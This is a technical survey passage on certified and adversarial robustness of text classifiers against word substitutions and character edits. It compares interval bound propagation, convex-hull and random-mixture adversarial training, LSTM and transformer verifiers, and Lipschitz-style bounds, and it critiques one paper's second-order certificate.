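For a classifier with a single logit, 70% confidence corresponds to a logit of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the allowed substitutions can lower a network's logit by at most d, they can change the predicted label only for reviews with a logit of d or less. IBP training makes d small for most reviews, so the remaining errors are mostly on reviews close to the decision boundary. After ordinary training or augmentation, d can be so large that substitutions can change even a confident prediction.

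The shares also apply to different numbers of errors. The attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 89% to 7.9%. It therefore flipped the label of about 81% of all reviews, and roughly 75% were both confidently classified and vulnerable. For the IBP-trained network, the attack flipped about 6% of all reviews, and less than 1% were confidently classified and vulnerable. These are estimates, because the confidence figures come from development reviews and the accuracies from test reviews.

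Most of the IBP-trained network's failures are therefore on reviews it mislabels even without substitutions. It mislabelled about 19% of reviews before any substitution, and substitutions could cause errors on at most another 7% or so. The ordinary network mislabelled 11% before substitution, and substitutions caused errors on at least another 81%. To improve its robust accuracy further, the IBP-trained network would largely have to get better at classifying unaltered reviews.

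Low confidence could serve as a warning sign for this network but not for the other two. Sending every review below 70% confidence to a human reader would have caught 86% of the errors that the attack caused. It might also have sent many reviews that withstood the attack. The analysis started from the errors, so it did not measure how many of those reviews had low confidence.

### The cost in clean accuracy

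IBP training reduced the clean accuracy of the convolutional network on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and that of the bag-of-words network on SNLI from 83% to 79%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points for SST with typing errors, 3.1 for SST with synonyms and 1.9 for AG News. Recurrent networks can lose more. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the IBP-trained LSTM was less accurate than the ordinary one by 13 points on IMDB and 8.5 points on AG News.

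The IMDB network classified only 86% of the unaltered training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews, so it did not lose accuracy by memorising its training data. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. One pass of IBP training took two to four times as long as an ordinary pass. But augmentation with four added copies of every text makes the training set five times as large, so it was not necessarily faster than IBP training.

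Whether the lost accuracy is worth it depends on how often the classifier faces an attacker. Suppose network A has the higher clean accuracy, network B has the higher robust accuracy, and a share q of texts comes from an attacker who always finds an error if one exists. With c for clean and r for robust accuracy, both networks make equally many errors when

q = (c_A − c_B) / [(c_A − c_B) + (r_B − r_A)]

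For the convolutional networks on IMDB, IBP training is better than ordinary training if attackers write more than 8 / (8 + 66.3), or 11%, of the reviews. This estimate uses the ordinary network's accuracy under attack and the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy, so the true threshold may be lower. On SST, IBP training is better than adversarial training if attackers write more than 9% of the texts when they use typing errors, or more than 63% when they use synonyms. When texts are short and words have few synonyms, adversarial training is therefore the better choice unless most texts come from attackers or the user needs a proof.

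### Adversarial training between synonyms

HotFlip is a weak attack to use in adversarial training, and later work looked for stronger ones. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) notes another drawback of IBP, which is that it needs both a list of synonyms and rules for each network architecture. Huang and colleagues had tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added.

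Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, proposed a method called ASCC that searches the convex hull of each word's substitutes, the smallest convex shape that contains their vectors. If v(s₁) to v(s_T) are the vectors of the allowed words, every point in the hull has the form

v̂ = w₁v(s₁) + … + w_T v(s_T), with all weights nonnegative and adding up to one

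The search starts with initial weights at every position and uses the gradient to adjust them to increase the loss. A penalty discourages spreading weight over several words, which keeps the result close to a real substitute. The network then learns to give the same prediction for the altered vectors as for the original text.

The hull is smaller than the box IBP uses. In the "good film" example, the hull excludes the point (0.6, 0.0), which made the IBP bound too low, and the lowest score over the hulls is the true minimum, 0.15. But the search follows gradients through a network that is usually not linear, so it can miss the worst point and does not guarantee robustness.

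On IMDB, ASCC gave the LSTM an accuracy of 79.0% under the genetic attack, compared with 64.7% for IBP training, and a clean accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 76.8%. The convolutional network's attack accuracies were much closer, at 78.2% for ASCC and 75.0% for IBP. ASCC's true robust accuracy could be above or below the 74.2% that IBP had certified for such a network. In Huang and colleagues' results, the full check lowered the score of their adversarially trained network by 2.2 points with synonyms, a drop that would leave ASCC above 74.2%, and by 49.1 points with typing errors, which would leave it well below.

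The shape of the search region matters a lot. When Dong and colleagues trained the LSTM on adversarial points in a ball around each word vector, its accuracy under attack was only 20.1%. A ball extends equally in every direction, so it can leave out real synonyms while including many vectors that don't correspond to any word.

Dong and colleagues trained a new LSTM in the ordinary way on fixed word vectors learned by ASCC. It reached 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors, so most of the gain in robustness came from moving the vectors of synonyms closer together. They also tested a classifier that treats all words linked by chains of neighbours as one word, and its accuracy was still 71.3%, with or without an attack. That is higher than the accuracy IBP certified for the LSTM or the bag-of-words network. A certified accuracy on IMDB is more impressive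 when it clearly exceeds this simple baseline.

ASCC also made BERT more robust on IMDB, raising its accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%. But clean accuracy fell sharply, from 92.2% to 77.5%, below that of the much smaller convolutional network trained with ASCC.

### Random points and worst points

During training, Zhou and colleagues' method, DNE, replaces each word's vector with a random mixture of the vectors of its synonyms and the synonyms' own synonyms. It then moves the mixture in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the points along the way. At test time, it averages the predictions for 16 random mixtures. The table gives their results for an LSTM on IMDB. The language-model filter removes about 65% of substitutes as unlikely, so the attack is stronger without it.

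| Training | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack with filter | Genetic attack without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 40.5% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 85.6% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
| IBP | 76.8% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 80.5% | 77.2% |

Removing the filter barely affected the IBP-trained network, which had trained on the unfiltered word lists. The network trained on random synonyms lost four fifths of its accuracy under attack, because its score with the filter had depended on the attacker having few words to choose from.

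Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of DNE one at a time, starting from a version with 75.4% accuracy under the unfiltered attack. Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points without the synonyms' own synonyms and by 34.6 without the search for damaging mixtures. Removing the search leaves only random mixtures, which are a form of data augmentation, so this second result supports the 2019 finding that a network needs to train on damaging versions, not just random ones.

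DNE had the highest accuracy under attack of these methods and lost little clean accuracy, but its scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The random mixtures at test time also make the classifier's probabilities noisy, which may disrupt an attack that relies on small differences between them. Some of the measured robustness could therefore come from the attack failing to find adversarial substitutions that exist.

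ASCC and DNE are also hard to compare with each other. Both papers report the same clean accuracy for an IBP-trained LSTM and the same accuracy under the filtered genetic attack, which matches Jia and colleagues' original result to the decimal. But Dong and colleagues report 59.6% accuracy for that network under the greedy attack PWWS, while Zhou and colleagues report 72.2%. Their versions of PWWS must have differed, perhaps in the words allowed, and the 12.6-point difference is larger than the gap between ASCC and DNE on any attack used in both papers.

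### Search combined with interval bounds

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, use intervals only for word replacements, which leave every other word in place. Deleting or repeating a word shifts everything after it, which intervals describe less well. Their method, A3T, therefore first searches for damaging deletions and repetitions. Around each text it finds, it builds an interval region that covers all the allowed synonyms, then trains on the highest loss bound among these regions. The resulting training loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the search can miss a deletion and the intervals can exaggerate the effect of the synonyms.

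Zhang and colleagues also checked every allowed version of each test text. The table gives exact robust accuracy on SST for a word-level network, with up to two changes of each kind.

| Training | Synonyms and deleted stop words | Synonyms and repeated words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 47.9% | 42.4% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 49.7% | 46.2% |
| HotFlip augmentation | 68.3% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
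| A3T | 71.2% | 62.7% | 59.8% |

Random augmentation again added only 1.6 to 3.8 points. A3T's lead over HotFlip grew as the changes became more varied, but its clean accuracy fell, reaching 77.7% with all three kinds of change, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary network. The version of A3T in the table tries every allowed deletion and repetition during training, which is practical only when there are few of them.

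The researchers could compare A3T with training on intervals alone in one character-level test on SST, where the attacker could swap two neighbouring characters and make one typing error. Clean accuracy was 77.0% after ordinary training, 70.2% with A3T and 58.8% with intervals alone. The effect on robustness is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report an exact robust accuracy of 47.0% with intervals alone and call it much lower than A3T's. Their table lists 48.7% for A3T, but the gain listed beside it implies 38.7%, as does the average they calculate over all their tests, so A3T may not have been more robust.

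### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on adversarial training mostly uses pretrained transformers and tests them with attacks, without computing certificates. Besides PGD, Wang and Lin tested two similar methods that move word vectors within a ball. On SST, BERT trained with these methods reached 8.6% and 10.7% accuracy under TextFooler, against 6.6% after ordinary training. For RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, one of the methods lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.4%. The small gains for BERT are consistent with the poor result Dong and colleagues got when they used a ball, though TextFooler also uses longer word lists than the earlier experiments.

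Wang and Lin left out ASCC and DNE because both need a list of synonyms in advance, and a defender may not know which words an attacker will use. This is a fair criticism of every method that trains on a fixed list, including IBP. Without ASCC and DNE, however, the benchmark does not show how the strongest adversarial training methods from 2020 and 2021 perform on newer networks.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, asked whether training against one attack protects against others. They studied search systems and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. An attack on a reward model succeeded if edits to a worse answer made it score higher than a better one. The edits were not limited to synonyms, and the attack could search for them for up to 512 steps.

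Training with HotFlip reduced HotFlip's success rate against the reward model from 95.3% to 68.3%. When a masked language model proposed the replacement words instead, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Combining four kinds of adversarial training also left this second attack with a success rate of 97.0%, although it needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Most of the errors remained but were harder to find. Tamber and colleagues found that the same models look much more robust when the attack is allowed fewer steps, so accuracies measured with small searches may overstate robustness. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons between answers fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

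In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) fine-tuned pretrained networks on small datasets and tested them on texts with random corruptions rather than adversarial ones. They explain that random noise in the word vectors is a weak form of training because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and so barely changes the loss. In 300 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two is typically about 0.06, whereas an adversarial change follows the gradient as closely as its limits allow.

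Their largest gains came with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. On a small set of banking questions, adversarial training raised LoRA's accuracy by 17 to 19 points on corrupted texts and by 23.6 points on clean ones. The gap between clean and corrupted texts did not shrink, so the main effect was better learning from little data. When the researchers trained all the weights, the average gain was 0.9 points.

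Spelling errors again needed a different approach from small shifts of the word vectors. In a task on word pairs with a missing letter, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% after adversarial training on the vectors and 61.2% with random noise. It rose to 65.1% when the training also included one-character edits selected as damaging using the gradient. None of the other networks had trained on spelling errors, so part of the gain may come from seeing any such errors rather than the most damaging ones.

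Cohen and colleagues did not compare their method with IBP training, which they consider hard to scale to large generative models. Most direct comparisons that report exact or certified results therefore still come from small networks, where IBP's bounds are tight enough for training.

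## Tighter proofs for recurrent networks, transformers and smooth models

Interval bounds are tight enough to train small networks, but they usually loosen as the network gets deeper or the text gets longer. They don't capture how the values in a layer vary together, so the next layer's bounds must cover combinations of values that no text can produce, and the excess carries through to later layers. A recurrent network such as an LSTM applies the same layer once per word, so a 200-word review can loosen the bounds as much as 200 layers would.

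Researchers have tried to get tighter proofs either by tracking dependencies between values, which takes more computation, or by limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes.

### How intervals widen with length and depth

Xie and Alanwar describe a recurrent network whose true values stay small while its intervals grow without limit. It keeps two numbers, p and q. For each word, it reads an input x between −ε and ε and computes

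p′ = 0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x  and  q′ = −0.6p + 0.6q + 0.5x

This rotates the point (p, q) by 45 degrees, moves it 15% closer to zero and adds the new input. The effect of old inputs fades, so the point never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But interval arithmetic encloses the rotated box in an upright one, which is √2 times as wide. Each step therefore multiplies the width by 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2, and after t words each interval has a radius of 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1). At 50 words, the radius is more than 22,000ε.

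They also constructed an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of every input fades, yet the interval for its output settles at a width of at least 0.94, however small ε is. An LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so this interval covers at least 47% of the possible range. In the LSTMs and GRUs they trained, the intervals stopped widening after a few dozen words because they had reached about their maximum width.

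Other recurrent networks, such as Mamba and minGRU, avoid this problem by updating each state value h separately as ah + u, where a lies between 0 and 1. Because the values do not mix and a is never negative, no terms cancel, and the intervals lose no precision from one word to the next. They can still be loose, because the ranges of a and u come from interval arithmetic within each step. This loss of precision within steps was large in the ordinarily trained networks that Xie and Alanwar tested.

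Training can offset some of the loss in LSTMs. Jia and colleagues used IBP to train an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but the training sequences had only three to ten words. The network needed several passes of ordinary training first, or it got stuck at a poor solution.

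Interval bounds lose precision quickly as transformers get deeper. A transformer's main component is self-attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of values from all positions, with weights that depend on the text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured how far the vector of one word could move before interval bounds failed to prove that the label stayed the same. On Yelp reviews, the average radius was 0.00031 for a one-layer transformer, 0.00000022 for two layers and 0.0000000007 for three. In all three networks, the nearest word that changed the label was at an average distance of 1.0 to 1.1, so the networks themselves did not become more fragile with depth.

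### Counting the changes in a recurrent network

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, certify LSTMs against combinations of substitutions, deletions and insertions. Their method, ARC, still uses intervals but keeps separate ones for different numbers of changes.

Suppose the text is "to the movie", and the attacker may delete one of the first two words and replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", which gives nine possible versions. After the first two words, ARC keeps one box for the LSTM's state with no deletion and another that covers the two possible states with one deletion, which come from processing only "to" or only "the". ARC then runs the LSTM from each box, once with "movie" and once with a box around the vectors of "film" and "movies". The four final boxes cover all nine versions.

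ARC saves most of its work by reusing states. If an attacker may replace up to three words in a 100-word text, each with one of eight alternatives, the text has about 83 million versions. ARC needs at most four boxes after each word, one for each number of substitutions from zero to three, and about 700 runs of the LSTM's basic step. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text, and also with the product of the limits on the different kinds of changes, so ARC is practical only when those limits are small.

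Keeping separate boxes lets ARC benefit from a limit on the number of changes, which plain interval bounds cannot do. For example, if a network adds up the contributions of its words, and each of a text's 30 words can lower the margin by 0.05, plain intervals allow a total drop of 1.5 even when the attacker may change only three words. ARC finds the correct drop of 0.15. ARC keeps the same kind of running count of changes that Xu, Shi and colleagues used for substitutions in 2020, but applies it to the network's internal state and also handles changes that alter the length of the text.

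ARC loses precision when it merges states. If a value lies in [1, 2] after one deletion and in [10, 12] after another, the merged interval is [1, 12], which includes many values that neither deletion can produce. The LSTM's intervals also widen from word to word, as in Xie and Alanwar's examples. According to Bouri and colleagues, ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions increases.

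Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with ARC and report that these networks withstood combinations of changes better than those trained with earlier methods. They note that more precise shapes could replace the intervals. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) had already used such shapes for LSTMs, mainly for speech recognition, and adjusted the shapes to each input.

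ARC relies on reading a text in order, so it does not apply to transformers. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that the main methods for transformers prove robustness to changes in the word vectors, which can represent substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

### Linear bounds for self-attention

Shi and colleagues replace the two numbers that IBP stores for each value with two linear functions of the word vectors, one never above the true value and the other never below it. This lets contributions cancel. Adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ gives exactly 2x₁, whereas interval arithmetic includes both contributions of x₂.

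Self-attention is harder to bound because it multiplies values that both depend on the text. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y lies in [l_y, u_y], then x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound. The same argument with (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + lₓ y − lₓ u_y

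If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the linear upper bound on xy is x. If the next layer subtracts x from the product, this bound implies that xy − x is at most 0, which is exact, whereas interval bounds allow values up to 1.

Softmax requires several such steps. The verifier bounds each exponential between two straight lines, adds the bounds, does the same for the reciprocal of the sum and then uses the rule for products. At the end, it has a linear function λ·x + b that never exceeds the classifier's margin. If one word's vector can move by at most ε from its original position x₀, the lowest possible value of this function is

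λ·x₀ + b − ε‖λ‖

where ‖λ‖ is the length of λ. A positive result proves that the label cannot change. The verifier repeats the calculation with different values of ε to find the largest one it can certify.

There are two ways to compute these functions. A backward pass starts from a later value and substitutes in the bounds of each earlier layer in turn. This gives tight results but is slow, because every position in a self-attention layer depends on all the others. A forward pass writes each value directly as a function of the perturbed words, which is faster but looser. Shi and colleagues use the forward pass for self-attention and the backward pass for the other layers. In a test on Yelp with small networks, the combined method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. The backward pass alone certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the forward pass alone 0.599 in 12 seconds.

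The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and layers of 256 and 512 units. The table gives average radii, measured as straight-line distance, for ten correctly classified test sentences. The sentences had at most 32 words when one word could change and at most 16 when two could. The researchers tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest damaging word, so no valid radius for one word can exceed the distance to that word.

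| Texts | Layers | Certified radius, one word | Distance to nearest damaging word | Certified radius, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.290 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.078 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.035 |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.229 |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.083 |

Linear bounds also lose precision with depth, but far more slowly than interval bounds. On Yelp, each added layer reduced the radius certified by linear bounds by a factor of two or three, and the interval radius by a factor of several hundred or more. With three layers, the linear radius was only about 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. The true radius may be smaller than that distance, because a closer vector that matches no word can also change the label.

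The radii reflect which words matter to the classifier. Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest certified radius in each of 100 sentences from SST, where annotators had rated how positive or negative each word is. These words were, on average, more strongly positive or negative than the words picked by gradient size (0.57 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 2).

To keep the bounds tight, the researchers removed the step in each layer that divides values by their standard deviation, which barely affected accuracy. They did not try BERT, which they considered too large for the methods of the time. An attack that can move only one or two words is also much weaker than one that can use the whole product set certified by Jia and colleagues, where every word in a review can change at once.

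### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another shape that records how values vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along a fixed list of directions, called generators. In symbols, its points are

c + e₁g₁ + … + e_m g_m, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

Two values that depend on the same eᵢ rise and fall together, so their effects can cancel in later layers. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains that an affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, which is generally not true of boxes. A square rotated by 45 degrees is a zonotope, so the recurrence with p and q causes no difficulty. Activation functions and products still require approximations, which add new generators.

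In the recurrence with p and q, each word adds a generator, so a 50-word text needs 50. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) suggests removing some generators along the way, which keeps the calculation fast but makes the shape larger. Xie and Alanwar saw this trade-off in trained GRUs. When they allowed more generators, a changed word could be further back in the text before the bounds became useless.

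Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, applied zonotopes to transformers in a verifier called DeepT. An ordinary zonotope has only flat sides and can't exactly represent a ball around a word vector, so they extended the shape to include such balls. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, note that DeepT also reduces the number of generators to save time and uses the fact that softmax weights add up to one, which interval methods don't use.

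DeepT certified radii that were on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. An average gain this large is possible only where the earlier bounds were very loose. On Shi and colleagues' one-layer Yelp network, the nearest damaging word was only about twice as far away as the certified radius, so no valid method could do much more than double the average radius. DeepT's advantage must therefore come mainly from cases such as deeper networks, where linear bounds lose most of their precision.

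In a second result, more relevant to word substitutions, Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They report a high success rate on texts for which checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Jia and colleagues had certified smaller networks against the same kind of attack. This kind of certificate is easier to interpret than a radius because it refers to a specific list of words.

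### Better bounds on products

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, return to linear bounds and improve the rule for products. Shi and colleagues always use the same upper bound, but there is a second one that is equally valid:

xy ≤ l_y x + uₓ y − uₓ l_y

Which of the two bounds is tighter depends on the values of x and y. Using the smaller one everywhere would be better, but the minimum of two linear functions is not linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues write this minimum with a ReLU function and apply existing methods for bounding ReLU, which give a weighted average of the two bounds. The weight α can be any number from 0 to 1, and setting it to 0 gives Shi and colleagues' method.

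A weighted average of two bounds can be tighter than either one. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and y = 1 − x. The upper bounds x and y on the product xy can each be as large as 1, but their average, (x + y)/2, is always 0.5. The true maximum is 0.25, which a zonotope calculation can find exactly. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e and y = 0.5 − 0.5e, the product is 0.25 − 0.25e², and e² cannot be negative, so the product is at most 0.25.

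The fast version of the method uses a simple rule to choose α = 0 or α = 1 for each product. In this example, that would still give a limit of 1. The slower version searches for good weights with gradient descent and stops when the bound on the margin becomes positive. Any weight between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an incomplete search can't produce a false certificate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight attention heads and 512 units per layer, and on TinyBERT, a four-layer version of BERT. They let one word's vector move and measured the distance as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. They used 140 verification problems for each of ten networks. The table gives the average time to find the largest certified radius on two graphics processors.

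| Network | Texts | Shi and colleagues' method | Simple rule | Search for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | SST | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| Three layers | SST | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 102 s |
| Six layers | SST | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| Six layers | Yelp | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT | SST | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |
| TinyBERT | Yelp | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 175 s |

With six layers, the search gave radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method, and the simple rule gave radii up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, the radii were at most about 2.7 times as large. These figures are maximums, not averages. With one layer, the methods performed about equally. The simple rule sometimes gave smaller radii than the original method, while the search did so in only one of the 1,400 problems.

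Another test suggests the typical gain can be much smaller. On the three-layer SST network, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared the proved lower limits on the margin. The search improved this limit by an average of 0.46%. An earlier method that tightens the bounds on softmax improved it by 1.18%, and combining the two improved it by 1.61%. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with DeepT, so it is unclear whether it is more precise than zonotopes.

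The search is also slow on whole texts. At 974 seconds per word, checking a 20-word sentence on a six-layer network would take more than five hours, and the results would cover only one changed word at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word vector may contain few meaningful words, and they suggest applying their method to regions built from real substitutes instead.

Exact verification of transformers is possible, but only for restricted designs. Liao and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, and gave the whole network to an optimisation solver. Their transformers, which predicted when a car would leave its lane, were generally more accurate than simpler networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. The study did not include text, so this may not hold for text classifiers.

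### A bound on the effect of each edit

All of these verifiers analyse a finished network separately for each text. If the network's sensitivity has a known limit, a much simpler proof is possible. A function f has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

For text, d can be the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. If f is the classifier's margin and its value on a text is m, then r edits can lower the margin by at most rK. The prediction is therefore safe against fewer than m/K edits. The constant K depends only on the network's weights, so a program computes it once. After that, one run of the network on a text gives m, and dividing by K gives the certified radius.

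A simple convolutional network shows where such a constant comes from. Suppose the network gives every window of k consecutive characters a score between −c and c, and adds up the scores to get the margin. Padding at both ends ensures that each character belongs to exactly k windows. Replacing a character changes the scores of k windows by at most 2c each, so the margin changes by at most 2kc. Deleting a character removes k windows and creates k − 1 new ones where the two sides meet. All other windows only move, which does not affect the sum, so the margin changes by at most (2k − 1)c. An insertion reverses a deletion, so the same bound applies. The constant K = 2kc therefore covers all three kinds of edit.

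With windows of three characters and scores of at most 0.05, K is 0.3, so four edits can lower the margin by at most 1.2. A margin of 1.3 therefore gives a certified radius of four edits. The calculation doesn't require listing the altered texts, and it takes the same time for any radius.

The constant K must cover the most damaging edit in any text, so it can greatly overstate the effect of an edit in a particular text. Making all the scores smaller doesn't help, because the margin and K shrink by the same factor. In this design, a text of 20 characters has 22 windows and a margin of at most 22c, so its radius cannot exceed three edits, however well the network has learned the task. Longer texts can have larger radii if the evidence for their label is spread over many windows.

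A certificate for character edits covers typing errors better than synonyms. Changing "found" to "discovered" takes eight character edits, so a radius of four does not cover it. If edits are counted in words instead, this substitution takes only one, but so does replacing "good" with "terrible". A classifier that withstands every one-word edit would have to keep its prediction even when the edit changes the correct label.

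### Growth Bound Matrices

A single constant treats all parts of the input alike. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced a more detailed limit, the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, ignoring signs, at every point in the permitted range. If the input changes by δ, then

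|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

This holds because the change in Fᵢ along a straight line equals the sum over j of δⱼ times the partial derivative of Fᵢ with respect to coordinate j, evaluated at some point on the line. Training with GBM adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which tends to make the network less sensitive to every coordinate.

The text "good film", used earlier to illustrate interval bounds, shows how such a matrix could certify a prediction. The classifier averages two word vectors and calculates a score of twice the first coordinate plus the second, minus 1.1, so the derivatives for each word are 1 and 0.5. Replacing "good" with "fine" changes its vector by (−0.4, 0.2), so the bound allows a drop of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Replacing "film" with "movie" allows another 0.2. The original score is 0.45, so the proved lower limit is −0.25 and the text is not certified, although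 the true minimum is 0.15.

Intervals around just these four words give a better limit, −0.05. The earlier interval limit of −0.15 also allowed for "great". The growth bound ignores the sign of each change, so it counts the 0.2 increase in the second coordinate of "fine" as a loss, although that increase raises the score. This example shows that a small M does not guarantee a tight certificate, but not that growth bounds are always worse than intervals.

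The same problem affects recurrent networks. Ignoring signs in the recurrence with p and q turns all four multipliers into 0.6. Applying the resulting matrix once per word makes the bound grow by 20% at each step, as it does with intervals, even though the true effect fades.

### A second-order extension

Bouri and colleagues extended GBM in 2026 with a method called S-GBT. It adds limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. The entry Tᵢⱼₖ limits the second derivative of output i with respect to coordinates j and k. During training, the method penalises the sums of all entries in both M and T. The paper's Proposition 1 states that

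|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The inequality is true, but it is never tighter than the bound from GBM alone. The matrix M already limits the derivatives everywhere, so its first-order term by itself covers the whole change. The second term is never negative, so adding it can only widen the range. The abstract nevertheless says that S-GBT gives tighter certified robustness.

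The proof loses its advantage at one step. It begins with the gradient at the original text x, for which a second-order correction is necessary, and then replaces that gradient with the larger values in M. Keeping the actual gradient would give

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ |Σⱼ (∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ)(x) δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The corrected formula can be much tighter. Take F(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. The first derivative is at most 2, so M is 2, and the second derivative is always 2, so T is 2. If x rises from 0.1 to 0.3, F rises by 0.08. GBM bounds this change by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and Proposition 1 bounds it by 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44. The corrected formula uses the gradient at 0.1, which is only 0.2, and gives the exact change, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.08.

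For a single input, the corrected formula gives a tighter bound than GBM whenever the change is smaller than 2(M − |F′(x)|)/T. It therefore helps most when the network is less sensitive at the original text than at its most sensitive point. For larger changes, GBM is tighter because the quadratic term in the corrected formula grows faster. A verifier could compute both bounds and use the smaller.

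The corrected formula would not work for the networks in the paper without further changes. The paper's convolutional network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value across all positions. When a different position becomes the largest, the gradient jumps, and the second derivatives on either side do not capture the jump. For example, max(0, x) has a gradient of zero at −0.1 and no curvature on either side of zero, so the corrected formula predicts no change when x rises from −0.1 to 0.2, but the function rises by 0.2. Bouri and colleagues recommend average pooling in their discussion of limitations, but their experiments use max-pooling.

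For the LSTM, the paper computes T only for the last step in each reading direction. The bound treats the state before that step as an input, and most of the words affect the output only through that state. A certificate for the whole text would also need a limit on how much the earlier words can change that state. The formula for T also omits some terms, including one that arises because the current word changes the output gate, which scales the effect of the previous cell state. Some entries of T can therefore be smaller than the derivatives they are supposed to limit. Proposition 1 still holds, but only because M is sufficient by itself.

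The penalties could still make a network more robust in practice, but the only evidence comes from attacks. Bouri and colleagues tested their networks with the genetic attack, PWWS and PSO. They did not use Proposition 1 to certify any test text, so the figures they call certified are not certified accuracies.

The attack results are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The paper measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the network had already classified correctly, while the published numbers for the older methods may cover all texts. The table therefore converts the PWWS results for S-GBT into shares of all test texts and gives two figures for GBM.

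| Texts | Network | S-GBT, share of all texts | GBM, if its figure covers only correctly classified texts | GBM, if its figure covers all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional | 63.8% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 76.1% | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 56.1% | 48.2% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 58.4% | 48.9% | 67.0% |

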